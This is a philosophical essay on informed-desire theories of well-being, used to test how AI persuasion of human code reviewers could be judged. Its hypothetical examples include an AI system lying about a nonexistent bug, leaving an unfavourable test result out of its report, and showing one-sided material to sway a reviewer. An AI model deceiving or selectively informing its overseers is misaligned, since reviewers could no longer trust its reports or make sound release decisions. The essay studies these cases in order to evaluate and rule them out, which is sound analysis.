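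But principles suited to real people may be too lenient. Suppose that affluent people ought to give a certain share of their income to those in dire need, and that almost none of them do. Deliberators who know this might settle for a smaller share. Southwood calls this the concessional fallacy, in which a theory gives the wrong answer because it concedes too much to how people actually are. He replies that the deliberators should ask whether people would still fail to give that share after agreeing to a principle that required it, rather than whether they give it now. Most people could never bowl a cricket ball at 160 kilometres an hour, however firmly they resolved to, but affluent people could give more money if they resolved to.

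Southwood's distinction is useful for evaluators. Suppose reviewers rarely open the test logs. An adviser who treated this as fixed might recommend replacing evidence with short, alarming warnings, because reviewers respond to those. A developer should first find out whether reviewers would read the logs if they had the time and had agreed to do so. If they would, their habit does not justify manipulating them. But a reviewer may be unable to follow a proof that a patch is unsafe no matter how hard she tries, and the distinction does not rule out misleading her for a good cause in that case.

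### Advice that could be justified

Shemmer proposes a constraint that comes closer to ruling it out. He begins by asking why an informed self's wishes for the actual self should matter. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often only because it suits John. An informed self could likewise want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, and that would not make hard work good for the actual self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's good, which is what the theory was trying to define.

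In the patch example, the informed reviewer may likewise want her actual self to believe in the invented bug, for the sake of the people who will use the software. That wish may be admirable, but it does not show that lying to the reviewer is an acceptable way to treat her.

In another of Shemmer's cases, a man undergoes a religious conversion while becoming fully informed. His new information permits the conversion but does not require it. The informed self wants the actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no good reason to, even after learning what his informed self wants. Shemmer concludes that an informed self should give only advice that someone could in principle justify to the actual self. The actual self need not be able to follow the justification, as long as someone he has good reason to trust could. Shemmer regards advice that fails this condition as an imposition.

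Someone about to drink petrol that he believes is gin could get this kind of justification, because evidence could show him what is in the glass. The reviewer could get it for "reject this patch", because the informed reviewer could point to the real fault. But nobody could justify "this patch mishandles leap years" to a well-informed person whom the reviewer trusts, because the claim is false. The verdict would pass on its own, so a developer who wants to exclude the lie also has to apply the constraint to what the AI system tells the reviewer.

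In Shemmer's final version, the informed self must assume that the actual self knows what she is recommending. Developers who keep this condition can't defend deception by pointing to its good results. Shemmer does allow the informed self to recommend some loss of autonomy if she can justify it, and preventing a dangerous release might seem to justify lying to a reviewer about a bug. But the lie would hardly work on a reviewer who knew it was a lie.

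Shemmer acknowledges that his constraint has counterintuitive results. In one example, a man in the mood for an action film sees one and hates it, although there is nothing wrong with it as an action film. He would have loved a drama. His informed self knows this from experience, but could have told him nothing beforehand that would have justified a change of plan. In a more troubling example, a man who despises gay people has an informed self who lost his prejudice after being stuck on an island with a gay man for two weeks. His informed self wants him to change too, but the man has no grounds for thinking the change was reasonable, and would conclude that his informed self had been confused or bewitched. On the constrained account, it is not good for him to give up his prejudice. Shemmer thinks we must either reject the account or revise our intuitions about well-being.

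This drawback may be partly acceptable when judging AI persuasion. It seems reasonable to stop an AI system from reshaping an evaluator's tastes, even if she would be glad of it afterwards. Protecting her prejudices is harder to defend, though the constraint still lets the system correct any false beliefs behind them by giving her evidence.

Even with this constraint, the test rejects the honest explanation. The patch is still unsafe and J* is still 0%, so the reviewer who goes from 40% to 70% still moves away from J*. Excluding the lie leaves the test with nothing to approve in this case, even though the AI system has corrected a real mistake.

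### Judging by the evidence available

The philosopher Steven Arkonovich argues that the advice model is itself liable to an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. He thinks its defenders can avoid the error only by accepting the main idea behind deliberative accounts, that a person's reasons depend on what she could conclude by deliberating well from her existing motivations. Shemmer's convert suggests how such an error could arise, since becoming informed changes the adviser and therefore his advice.

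Robertson points out that Bernard Williams's account of reasons, the best-known deliberative account, requires much less than full information. The man who should go to the library only needs to know that he is ignorant and that his ignorance will put him at a disadvantage. That knowledge can motivate him to go without removing his reason for going, as knowing what is in the books would.

This suggests a second repair to the informed-evaluator test, which is to compare the reviewer's judgment with a limited baseline, a judgment based on specified information instead of all of it. Let JE be the judgment the reviewer would reach if she reasoned well from the evidence available at the time. In the hard case, JE is 70%. The honest explanation moves her from 40% to 70%, which reduces her distance from JE from 30 points to zero, so it passes. The invented bug moves her from 40% to 10%, which doubles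 the distance to 60 points, so it fails. The repair also works for the extra check, because a reviewer who reasons well from inconclusive results will see that she should run it.

Whether an explanation passes depends partly on which evidence counts as available. Gibbons, in *Things That Make Things Reasonable*, distinguishes the fact that you are out of milk from facts about your perspective, such as whether you know it, are in a position to know it, or merely believe it. A reviewer's perspective can likewise include only the results she has read, or everything she could have found out. Suppose the AI system ran one more test, which the patch failed, and left it out of its explanation. With that result, the evidence would support only a 5% chance that the patch is safe. If JE covers only the evidence the reviewer saw, it is still 70% and the misleading explanation passes. If JE also covers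 what the system knew, it is 5% and the explanation fails. Developers have a strong reason to count the system's own evidence as available, because otherwise a system could pass by hiding unfavorable results.

Even that doesn't cover tests the system could have run but didn't. A system that chooses which tests to run can influence what the evidence supports without hiding anything, so a developer would also need rules about which tests the system must run.

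A smaller version of the conditional fallacy remains even with the limited baseline. Robertson's deliberately contrived case against Williams involves Emma, who has a brain condition that leaves her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma has a reason to take the pill, yet a version of her who could deliberate soundly about it would refuse it. Evaluators face a more ordinary version of the problem. A reviewer who tends to misread test results should ask a colleague to check them, but if she had already reasoned perfectly from the same results, she would have no need to ask. The limited baseline therefore still gives the wrong answer for judgments about her own reliability, and a developer would do better to measure how often she makes mistakes.

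The biggest problem with the limited baseline is that it no longer corrects for misleading evidence. If the man with the cherry allergy has no evidence that he has it, an AI system that recommends the pie has done nothing wrong by this test. In Rawls's terms, the baseline has moved from the objectively rational plan to the subjectively rational one. That may be the right way to judge whether an AI system treated someone properly, but a developer can't use it to determine whether she reached the right verdict. In the hard case, the reviewer reads the evidence correctly, approves the patch at 70%, and releases software with a serious fault.

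## Whether the informed self is still the same person

A developer who wants evaluators to reach the right verdict, and not only one that fits their evidence, has a reason to ask what they would conclude if they knew much more. But learning changes people. Someone who knew everything about her own life and the lives she could have led would probably have different tastes and a different temperament, and might care about different things. The actual person could reasonably ask why this other woman's wishes should decide what is good for her.

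### Rosati's argument

The philosopher Connie Rosati developed this worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). One case, as Norlin (1995) describes it in a review of the article, is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her informed self has to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, which takes empathy. The woman herself may have very little empathy, and if so she may not care what a more empathetic version of her wants. Rosati's argument runs roughly as follows:

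1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about or could care about.
2. Full information about her life requires emotional capacities, such as empathy, that she may lack.
3. Acquiring those capacities would change what moves her.
4. She may therefore be indifferent to what her informed self wants for her, and deny that this self speaks for her.
5. So what her informed self wants for her may not be good for her.

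As Shemmer reports, Rosati's first premise requires only that a person would feel some pull toward a good thing on learning that her informed self wanted it for her. The thing doesn't have to attract her already. If a bad mood keeps her from feeling that pull, this doesn't count against the informed self, because Rosati has in mind someone who is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

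Norlin compares the tactless woman to someone who hates chocolate. The chocolate-hater doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. The comparison seems unfair because the chocolate lover hasn't learned anything the chocolate-hater missed, whereas the empathetic self understands something true about the woman's friendships. Norlin leaves open, as an empirical question, whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted.

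The tactless woman could use much of the informed self's advice even without more empathy. If she would hate to lose her friends, she can act on a warning that they have begun to avoid her without sharing their feelings. Her friends may also have a moral claim to kinder treatment, whatever she cares about, but the argument is only about her own good. It applies when the advice depends on sympathy itself, for example when the informed self recommends a gentler kind of friendship that only someone with more empathy could enjoy.

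Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, traces how theorists arrive at an adviser so different from the person being advised. The first corrections only supply missing facts, as with the glass of bleach. But someone may believe his friends when they say opera would enrich his life, and still not want to go until he has heard some. Another person might find stand-up comedy rewarding if he were less shy, or parenthood if he were less impatient. Each correction resembles the one before it, but the last ones correct the person's character.

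It is also hard to tell which changes of character are corrections. Noggle imagines that he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, and might leave philosophy for an M.B.A. if he became more worldly. A belief is correct if it is true, but no similar test seems to identify the correct temperament without first assuming what a good life is. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks a person can learn that an ideal observer disagrees with him and answer "So what?" without showing any contempt for reason.

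### Identity and authority

Shemmer quotes Rosati's remark that a person may contend that her informed self is "not really her". Rosati is asking whether the informed self has authority, meaning whether the actual person should accept the informed self's wishes as a standard for her own. The remark sounds like a claim about numerical identity, the relation that makes a sixty-year-old woman the same individual as the girl she once was, but Rosati doesn't think the informed self has to be the same person in this sense.

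Being the same person is neither necessary nor sufficient for having authority over someone's choices. A man who makes plans while drunk at midnight is the same person when he wakes up sober, but those plans have no authority over the next day. Someone who puts her sister in charge of her medical decisions gives authority to a different person. Proving that the informed self is numerically the same person would therefore not answer Rosati's objection.

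Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. The mathematician's wish to work on a hard problem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. On the advice model, the mathematician would allow for the labourer's lack of training and wouldn't recommend the problem to him. But the mathematician's own priorities could still shape his advice. He might think any life without mathematics is a poor one, and want the labourer to give up his evenings with friends to study.

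David Sobel's 1994 article *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* describes a more extreme possibility. The informed self has known a far higher level of existence than the actual self ever will. As crazy88 explains the objection, she may see the actual self's life as people might see their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that the actual self would be better off dead. Sobel's objection allows that death may sometimes be best for a person. But the informed self would be judging the actual self's life by how far it falls short of her own, even though the actual self has never lost anything.

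Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's article, dismisses the idea that the informed self would feel contempt for the person she advises as an obvious anthropomorphism. Full information doesn't by itself make anyone contemptuous of people who lack it, but the informed self is a version of a human being, and human beings judge by comparison. A theorist could remove that habit from her, but that would make her even less like the person she advises and strengthen Rosati's objection. Replacing the single informed self with a parliament of many, who would vote and bargain, may not help either. Crazy88 and a co-author considered this proposal and thought that Sobel's objection would probably still apply.

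Evaluators face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a reviewer scores two patches 6 and 8 out of 10. Her informed self sees every weakness in both, compares them with the best code anyone could write, and gives them 1 and 2. An AI system then persuades the reviewer that everything her team produces is worthless, and she gives both patches a 1. Both scores are much closer to the informed scores, so the influence passes the informed-evaluator test, even though the reviewer can no longer tell which patch is better.

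### Choosing whether to defer

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith goes further than Rosati and asks why any hypothetical self should have authority that the actual person has not chosen to give it. He had been inclined toward a view much like the full-information account, but covering everything a person should value, not just her own good. He came to doubt it partly by trying to picture the informed self concretely. A being with full information would need a mind far larger than any human's, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

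Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world. It is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He doesn't think this settles the matter. Like Rosati, he doesn't think numerical identity would settle it either, since such accounts might need only a looser psychological connection.

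One of Carlsmith's examples is closer to AI persuasion. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do this to her too. The book contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic, and she would be glad afterwards that she had read it. She can describe it as brainwashing or as a window onto a more compelling way of life. She already knows which description she would prefer after reading it, but she can't infer from this which is right, as Sidgwick saw about the contented pig.

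Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are candidate advisers, and that a person chooses how far to defer to them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that "your counterfactual self does not bind you," and that the friend could reject that self and the parts of himself that led to it.

Some desires can still be corrected on this view. Carlsmith accepts that someone who already values a thing can be mistaken about how to get it, so the woman who wants water is still wrong to drink the bleach. His view has more trouble when a person's values seem mistaken. If the tactless woman refuses to listen to an informed self who understands her friends better than she does, Carlsmith can hope she will reconsider, but he can't appeal to the informed self as an authority she has to obey. This is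 a real drawback for anyone who thinks she is missing something.

### Concerns that the two selves share

Rosati qualifies her objection by conceding that people can give authority to the informed self as long as that self addresses the concerns that made them want a better-informed view. A woman who wonders whether she would like living in a small town, for example, wants to know about the winters, the neighbours and how lonely she would be. An informed self who answers from knowledge of these things has some authority over her decision, even if learning them has changed her in other ways. But if that self has become an ascetic who thinks that jobs and homes don't matter, it has not answered her question.

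This concession covers many ordinary cases, but Rosati worries that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that she might acquire traits her actual self would find repugnant. The informed self could then know all about small towns and still give advice that the woman has good reason to distrust.

*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) defends the informed self against both this worry and a related one. Rosati had argued that full-information accounts can't properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify someone with her current motives, and her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are already among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, an informed self with more empathy is closer to the person she wants to be, so she has her own reason to listen to that self.

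This reply works well for people who hold the relevant ideal, but less well for a woman who is proud of her bluntness and regards tact as a form of dishonesty. Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information brings about are beneficial, which would cover her too. But if "beneficial" means that her informed self would approve of the changes, Beaulieu is assuming the authority that Rosati questions. If it means that the changes serve concerns she already has, the reply again depends on what those concerns are.

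A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that improving a person in small steps, with each version of her approving the next, could also keep the two selves connected. People do come to trust their changed selves gradually. But a long series of approved steps can end somewhere the first version would have refused to go, and a patient persuader could exploit this.

Limiting how much the informed self knows would also help. Norlin thinks that Rosati might accept an account on which "full information" means everything that the person is capable of knowing. The informed self would then need no capacities that the person lacks, so the second premise of Rosati's argument would no longer apply. Similarly, Carlsmith trusts a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time with unlimited patience but is not much smarter than he is. He trusts it partly because it is more like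 him than a galaxy-sized brain would be. But a limited adviser also has some of the person's limitations. If the tactless woman can't understand how her friends feel, this version of her can't understand it either, and so can't explain it to her.

### Adding information and keeping the motives

An obvious way to keep the informed self the same person is to give her new information without changing her motives. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for the glass of bleach, an AI system would keep the woman's values and replace only her beliefs. Sobel describes a related view held by the philosopher Donald Hubin, who gives authority to what a person actually wants for its own sake (her intrinsic desires) and uses information to find the best means of satisfying those desires. If she gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake.

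This works whenever beliefs can be cleanly separated from motives, as they can in the bleach case. Carlsmith describes an imaginary robot, Clippy, for which this would always be possible. Clippy's programmers have written its only goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, into a separate part of its design, so someone could make Clippy far better informed and check that the goal was still the same. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such separate part. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so there is nothing equally definite to hold fixed. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy, and that getting coherent values out of it would not be simple.

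The difficulty is clearest when the information is vivid. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity can be expected to save several lives, but he is inclined to spend the money on a grand piano. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means, or saw it for himself, he would want to give the money away. He already knew the figures, so he wouldn't have learned a new fact in the usual sense. It's unclear whether he would have properly understood the old facts for the first time or acquired a new motive, and he might not be able to tell.

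Full-information theorists can't easily drop the vividness requirement, since Sidgwick and Brandt both made it part of being informed. An informed self with only the bare facts would miss what these theorists thought most important, but no one can guarantee that her motives will stay the same if she has vivid experience too.

Noggle proposes to hold less of the person fixed. He bases his account of well-being on a distinction between the central concerns that make someone the person she is and her more peripheral ones. A similar rule for the informed self would let information change her taste in food or music but not her deepest commitments. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but anyone applying the rule would first have to find out which of a person's concerns are central, and vivid experiences sometimes change those too.

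### Whether a patch will crash, and how much risk to accept

For some evaluations, it matters little whether the informed self is still the same person. If the question is whether a patch will crash, the informed reviewer's answer would be just as useful if she had become somebody else altogether. Even a fully informed saboteur would know the answer, although he might not admit it. Noggle thinks the idea of an ideal observer owes much of its appeal to questions like this one. A theory of knowledge can leave out whatever is peculiar to someone's point of view, because what is true for one person is true for everyone, but a theory of well-being has to include it, because what makes one person well off may not do the same for another.

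Many evaluations also require the evaluator to decide what is good enough. Suppose the actual reviewer and the informed reviewer agree that a patch has a 2% chance of causing a severe outage. The actual reviewer thinks an outage would be 40 times as bad as the patch is useful, so the expected loss is 0.8 times the benefit and she approves the patch. Her informed self has lived through a severe outage and thinks another would be 100 times as bad, so the expected loss is twice the benefit and she rejects it. Someone who thinks an outage is *k* times as bad as the patch is useful will accept a risk of up to 1/*k*, which is 2.5% for the actual reviewer and 1% for the informed one.

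Now an AI system shows the actual reviewer some interviews with people who worked through a bad outage, and she changes her mind and rejects the patch. She has reached the same verdict as the informed reviewer, so the influence passes the test. Whether it should pass depends on why the informed reviewer's figure is 100.

She may have learned that outages last for days when she had assumed hours, and that users lose data permanently. If so, the higher figure corrects a factual error in the actual reviewer's estimate, and the interviews are a legitimate way to inform her, though a dry incident report with the same facts should persuade her too.

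Alternatively, the memory of the outage may have made the informed reviewer too fearful. At a 2% risk, someone who had lived through fifty releases would remember about one disaster and forty-nine ordinary days on which users got the improvements they were waiting for. The AI system showed the reviewer only the disaster, so the interviews give her an unbalanced picture of the decision even if every word in them is true.

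The informed reviewer might also give all these facts their due weight and have come to care more about users who lose data than about users who have to wait. In that case, neither reviewer is making a mistake that more evidence could reveal. The developer asked the actual reviewer how much risk was tolerable because her standards were the ones that counted. Using the informed reviewer's standards instead means consulting someone else, even though the two women share a name and history. Rosati's objection to the informed-evaluator test is strongest in cases like this.

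A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking the reviewer separately how likely an outage is and how much risk would be acceptable. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.5% and her limit at 2.5%. By her own standard, she should reject the patch if better tests show a 4% risk and approve it if they show 2%. Either way, the developer has used better information about the patch without asking what a transformed version of the reviewer would tolerate.

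The separation is not perfect, because her limit depends partly on what she believes about outages, so she should read a balanced incident report before she sets it. People also don't usually have a precise limit in mind, and a reviewer may make one up when asked. But if she has set a limit and an AI system's explanation then moves it, the developer can at least ask her which fact changed her mind. An answer such as "I didn't know that users would lose data" supports the change much better than "I just feel differently now."

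Carlsmith's view suggests that the reviewer could also decide in advance to defer. She might agree that colleagues who have been through a severe outage should set the limit, because she trusts their experience more than her own. Their standard would then have authority over her decision because she gave it that authority. An AI system that only predicts she would defer if she knew what they know doesn't have her permission to apply their standard.

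### Judging on someone else's behalf

People who check AI systems often work for someone else, whose standards may differ from their own. Suppose the reviewer's employer releases patches only when the risk of a severe outage is below 1%. She should reject the patch with a 2% risk, even though she would accept that risk herself. An AI system that reminds her of the policy moves her towards the right verdict, even if her informed self would be more relaxed about outages than she is. If the policy allowed risks of up to 3%, an informed self who dreaded outages would have a reason to argue for a stricter policy, but not to apply one secretly.

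Some employers give vaguer instructions, such as to reject any unreasonably risky patch, and leave the reviewer to interpret them. The informed reviewer's different character may then be an advantage. An employer might well prefer a reviewer who had lived through an outage, and if so, the actual reviewer can't object that the stricter standard isn't hers. But the employer might equally have hired her because the last reviewer was too cautious. Whether the actual or the informed reviewer is the better guide therefore depends on why the employer relies on her judgment.

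In other roles, becoming informed would defeat the purpose of asking. Developers may ask someone to rate letters because she reacts much as the recipients would. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has drunk many good wines and developed a fine palate that the actual self lacks. If the rater developed a similarly refined taste in prose, she might write better letters, but her reactions would be less typical of ordinary readers. An AI system that educated her taste would therefore make her less useful for the job, even if she enjoyed the education and had good reason to want it.

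If the patch is for a system that handles emergency calls, most of the risk falls on callers who have never heard of the reviewer or her employer. A full-information account of the reviewer's own good gives her no authority over how much danger they should face, however much she knows. The callers' own informed judgments would have a better claim to that authority, but the callers would probably disagree with one another. So someone has to set a limit on the risk through a procedure the callers could accept as fair, such as a public regulator's decision, and the reviewer's job is to find out whether the patch meets that limit.

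## Whether anyone could take in all the information

Checking whether a patch meets a limit on risk can take more reading than one person could do. In theory this is easy to solve, because the informed self is imaginary and a theorist can give her any knowledge the argument needs. Some critics reply that nobody could have all that knowledge, even in theory. If they are right, there may be no judgment J* for the reviewer to move closer to.

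The critics make two separate claims. The capacity claim is that a finite mind can't hold all the information or check that it fits together. The perspective claim is that nobody, however large their mind, could appreciate every way of living from a single point of view. A better memory would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

### Reading two million lines of code

Suppose the patch belongs to a program with two million lines of code. At 400 lines an hour, the reviewer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read the program once. If her colleagues changed 1,000 lines each working day, they would make 625,000 line changes before she finished, and some of what she had read would be out of date. If she misread one line in 10,000, she would misread about 200 lines.

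Reading every line correctly still wouldn't be enough, because faults often come from the way that parts of a program combine. Imagine a program with these four requirements:

- Fast mode is always on.
- Fast mode never encrypts a file.
- The program encrypts or logs every file.
- The program encrypts every file that it logs.

Any three of these four requirements can hold together, but not all four. Since fast mode is on, the program can't encrypt a file, so it has to log the file, which means it has to encrypt it. A reviewer who checked the requirements three or fewer at a time would find nothing wrong.

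One way to find the conflict is to draw up a truth table. The requirements involve three basic claims about any given file: that fast mode is on, that the program encrypts the file, and that it logs the file. Each claim is true or false, which makes eight combinations, and none satisfies all four requirements. With *n* basic claims there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each new claim doubles the size of the table. Ten claims give 1,024 combinations. A hundred give about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

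Truth tables are slow, though, and there are faster methods. In the example, the first requirement rules out half of the combinations at once. Engineers and organisers often face problems of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* mentions checking the specifications for a circuit board or a conference schedule. Nobody has shown that checking for consistency has to be hopelessly slow, because whether some method is efficient for every set of claims is a form of the P versus NP question, which is still open. The capacity claim depends only on the much weaker point that a human reviewer, with a human memory and a few working years, can't do all the checking.

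The philosopher Christopher Cherniak thought that his colleagues ignored such limits too readily. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argued that a creature can have beliefs and desires with only minimal rationality, which allows for an imperfect ability to make deductions. Cherniak (1983) made a similar complaint about memory, which almost all philosophers had idealized. They could say in defense that forgetfulness and carelessness are problems for teachers and engineers, but Cherniak argued that the actual structure of human memory matters to philosophy too.

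On Cherniak's view, a reviewer who misses the conflict between the four requirements is still rational. An informed self who never misses such a conflict has an ability that rationality doesn't require and that no human has. Evaluating AI systems is also partly an engineering problem, so even philosophers who think forgetfulness doesn't merit philosophical attention should account for it here.

The limit on how much a person can take in is also a problem for theories of a person's good. If someone faces twenty yes-or-no decisions, and each combination of answers leads to a different life, she has about a million possible lives to consider. Her informed self would need more than fifty million years to live through each one for fifty years.

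### Living every life

A big enough mind with enough time could get through the code, and perhaps the fifty million years. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is still unworkable. According to crazy88's post, his argument depends on two assumptions about experience.

One assumption is that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them. A man who is thinking of becoming a monk can study the monastery's timetable and talk to the monks, but he may still have little idea what thirty years of near silence would be like for him. The other assumption is that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel gives the example of a person's possible first kisses. After many kisses, nobody can experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone.

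The informed self therefore can't just live her possible lives in a row and remember them all. If she had already been a film star, she would enter the monastery with memories of the parties. Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is what he calls an amnesia model:

1. The informed self lives one of the lives open to her, from the inside.
2. She forgets it, so that it can't affect how she experiences the next one.
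3. She does the same with every other life.
4. All her memories come back, and she decides which life would be best for her actual self.

Sobel's objections are mostly about the last step, where the informed self has to judge each life from memory. She remembers each one as someone who has also lived all the others. The monk experienced his contentment as peace, but someone who also remembers being a film star may see it as timidity. She may also find the film star's excitement childish because she remembers being a monk. If remembering a life is this different from living it, the informed self may be unable to evaluate the lives properly, even though she has lived them all.

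A defender could give the fully informed person a perfect memory of how each moment felt. If the only question were which life felt most pleasant, that might be enough, and informed selves with very different characters should give the same answer. But full-information theorists ask what she would *want*, and she may want things other than pleasant feelings. She might remember exactly how peaceful the monk felt and still have to decide how much his peace was worth, from a point of view that neither he nor the film star ever had.

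Sobel also suggests that the process might drive her insane, which would make her advice worthless. Defining the informed self as sane may not help because, as crazy88's post points out, anyone similar enough to the actual person to set the standard for her good might be driven insane by getting all those memories back. A sane informed self would then be too different from the actual person to set that standard. This objection seems weaker than the one about memory, since it rests on a guess about how a mind would react to something that has never happened to anyone.

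Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), raised the related worry that repetition can leave a person bored, bitter or indifferent. The amnesia should prevent this while she is living the lives, because each one seems to be her first. It is less clear whether she would still avoid it when she suddenly remembers them all.

### Too many voices

Another of Sobel's objections would apply even if the amnesia model worked. People's outlooks change as they get older, so a person has a series of informed selves, one for each time in her life. A woman's informed self at 20 and her informed self at 50 could know all the same facts and still disagree about what is good for her.

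crazy88's post considers three ways out. A theorist could pick one age and ignore the rest, but any choice seems arbitrary. She could claim that all the informed selves would agree, but this seems unlikely and would need a substantial argument. Or she could combine their views, which raises the question of how to weigh them.

Suppose the informed self at 20 gives a life of travel 9 points and a settled life 3, while the informed self at 50 gives them 4 and 7. If we add the scores, travel wins by 13 to 10. But perhaps the older self uses numbers more cautiously, so that each of her points is worth three of the younger self's. The settled life then wins by 24 (3 + 21) to 21 (9 + 12). We can't tell from the scores which conversion is right. Economists have the same problem when they compare the strength of two people's preferences, and a parliament of informed selves who vote and bargain would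 also need rules about how much each vote counts.

### An adviser with no point of view

Rosati goes further than Sobel and doubts that the idea of a fully informed adviser makes sense. As Norlin explains Rosati's argument, a person deciding whether to be sympathetic and attentive to others, or to stay firmly oblivious to them, is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change what someone likes. To appreciate either life fully, the person already has to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other.

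Shemmer gives a shorter version of the argument, which he attributes to Sobel and Rosati. A fully informed person would have to know how people with every sort of life would experience any event. To compare these experiences, she would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which is impossible.

The requirement that she do this at the same time seems too strong. People compare two symphonies by listening to one, remembering it, and then listening to the other. But this reply leads back to Sobel's point about memory, because how a life is remembered depends on who remembers it. A sympathetic adviser to the tactless woman may remember a blunt life as cruel, while a blunt adviser may remember a sympathetic life as endless fussing. An adviser who is neither might remember both lives fairly but have no view about which is better.

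Critics disagree about how much this proves. Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's account as it is usually stated, but that his own revised version can avoid it. Norlin thinks Rosati never shows that a fully informed adviser is impossible, and only insists that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Sobel, who did as much as anyone to raise these problems, wrote in his later article that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible theories of well-being available.

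Ordinary life gives some support to Norlin's doubts. A man who has gone from callous to kind can remember both ways of living, and he usually has a firm opinion about which is better. But his opinion comes from the person he is now, and a man who had changed in the opposite direction might be just as firm. Rosati's argument is therefore more convincing as an objection to a neutral ranking of lives than as a proof that nobody could rank them. It also has little force when the lives don't call for different characters, as with two similar jobs in neighbouring towns.

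### Asking for less information

A theorist can reply that the informed self may need only the relevant information, just as a reviewer doesn't need to know the ages of the programmers' children. Some of the best-known accounts already require less than full information. Lewis's does, and Sobel points out that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs.

The theorist then has to say what makes a fact relevant. The natural test, whether learning the fact would change the person's judgment, is hard to apply because some facts matter only in combination. If one part of a program reports distances in miles and another treats them as kilometres, neither fact would worry the reviewer until she knew the other. So to tell which facts are relevant, someone would have to know how she would respond to every combination of them, which is close to knowing her fully informed judgment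 already.

The definition also includes facts that would change a person's judgment for bad reasons. A man who needs an operation might refuse it after watching a video of one, and a reviewer might reject a patch after learning that its author had insulted her. A theorist could count as relevant only the facts that *should* change a person's judgment, but would then need a standard for good reasons. For questions about a person's good, the account was meant to provide roughly that standard.

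The reviewer's question about the patch is easier. A line of code is relevant if the patch's behaviour depends on it, whatever she would think on reading it. Software tools can trace many of these dependencies. If they reduce two million lines to 8,000, she can read the relevant code in 20 hours.

Norlin also requires less than full information, only everything the person is capable of knowing. He considers the choice between full and limited information a fairly small disagreement among theorists who otherwise have much in common. He thinks it matters more whether they take the good to be the same for everyone or relative to each person.

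The details of the limit matter to developers, though. The reviewer can read any line in the program, but not all of them. In an eight-hour day she can read 3,200 lines. She could choose them in an enormous number of ways, and most selections would leave out the faulty line. "Everything she is capable of knowing" therefore doesn't identify a single body of information, so developers would have to specify which files she reads and for how long.

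Loeb also pointed out that if a person's good depends only on the science of her own day, it changes implausibly with the date. A smoker in 1900 could have learned everything then known about tobacco and still not known that it causes lung cancer. It would be strange to conclude that smoking was better for her than for a smoker today. The limited baseline, which uses only the evidence available to the reviewer, has the same problem.

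The remaining option is to keep the demand for full information and imagine an informed self whose mind is large enough to meet it. This addresses the capacity claim, but it brings back Rosati's question about whether such a person has any authority over the actual one. It doesn't help with the perspective claim, since a larger mind would still have to judge the lives from some particular perspective.

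### What this means for judging AI persuasion

The perspective claim has little bearing on whether a patch will crash or a proof is valid. A reviewer can remember one file while reading the next, and she can follow each step of a proof without becoming a different sort of person. If an AI system persuades her that step 12 has a gap, the influence was accurate as long as the gap exists. Perspective matters only when she also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because someone who has lived through a severe outage may no longer be able to see the decision as they did before.

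This problem matters much more when AI systems advise people about how to live. Suppose an evaluator scores an AI system's advice to a man deciding whether to give up his career and look after his father. To say what he would want with full information, she would need to know what each life would be like for him and which version of him should compare them, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply directly. She can still check whether the system got the costs of care right, or whether it ignored something the man said he cared about, without deciding which life is better.

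Judgments of taste can raise a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose an evaluator has to compare two drafts of a detective story. Once she has read one, she knows who the murderer is and can't read the other with the same suspense. A developer could give each draft to a different group of readers to find out which one people generally enjoy more, but that wouldn't show which draft this evaluator would have preferred if she could have read both fresh.

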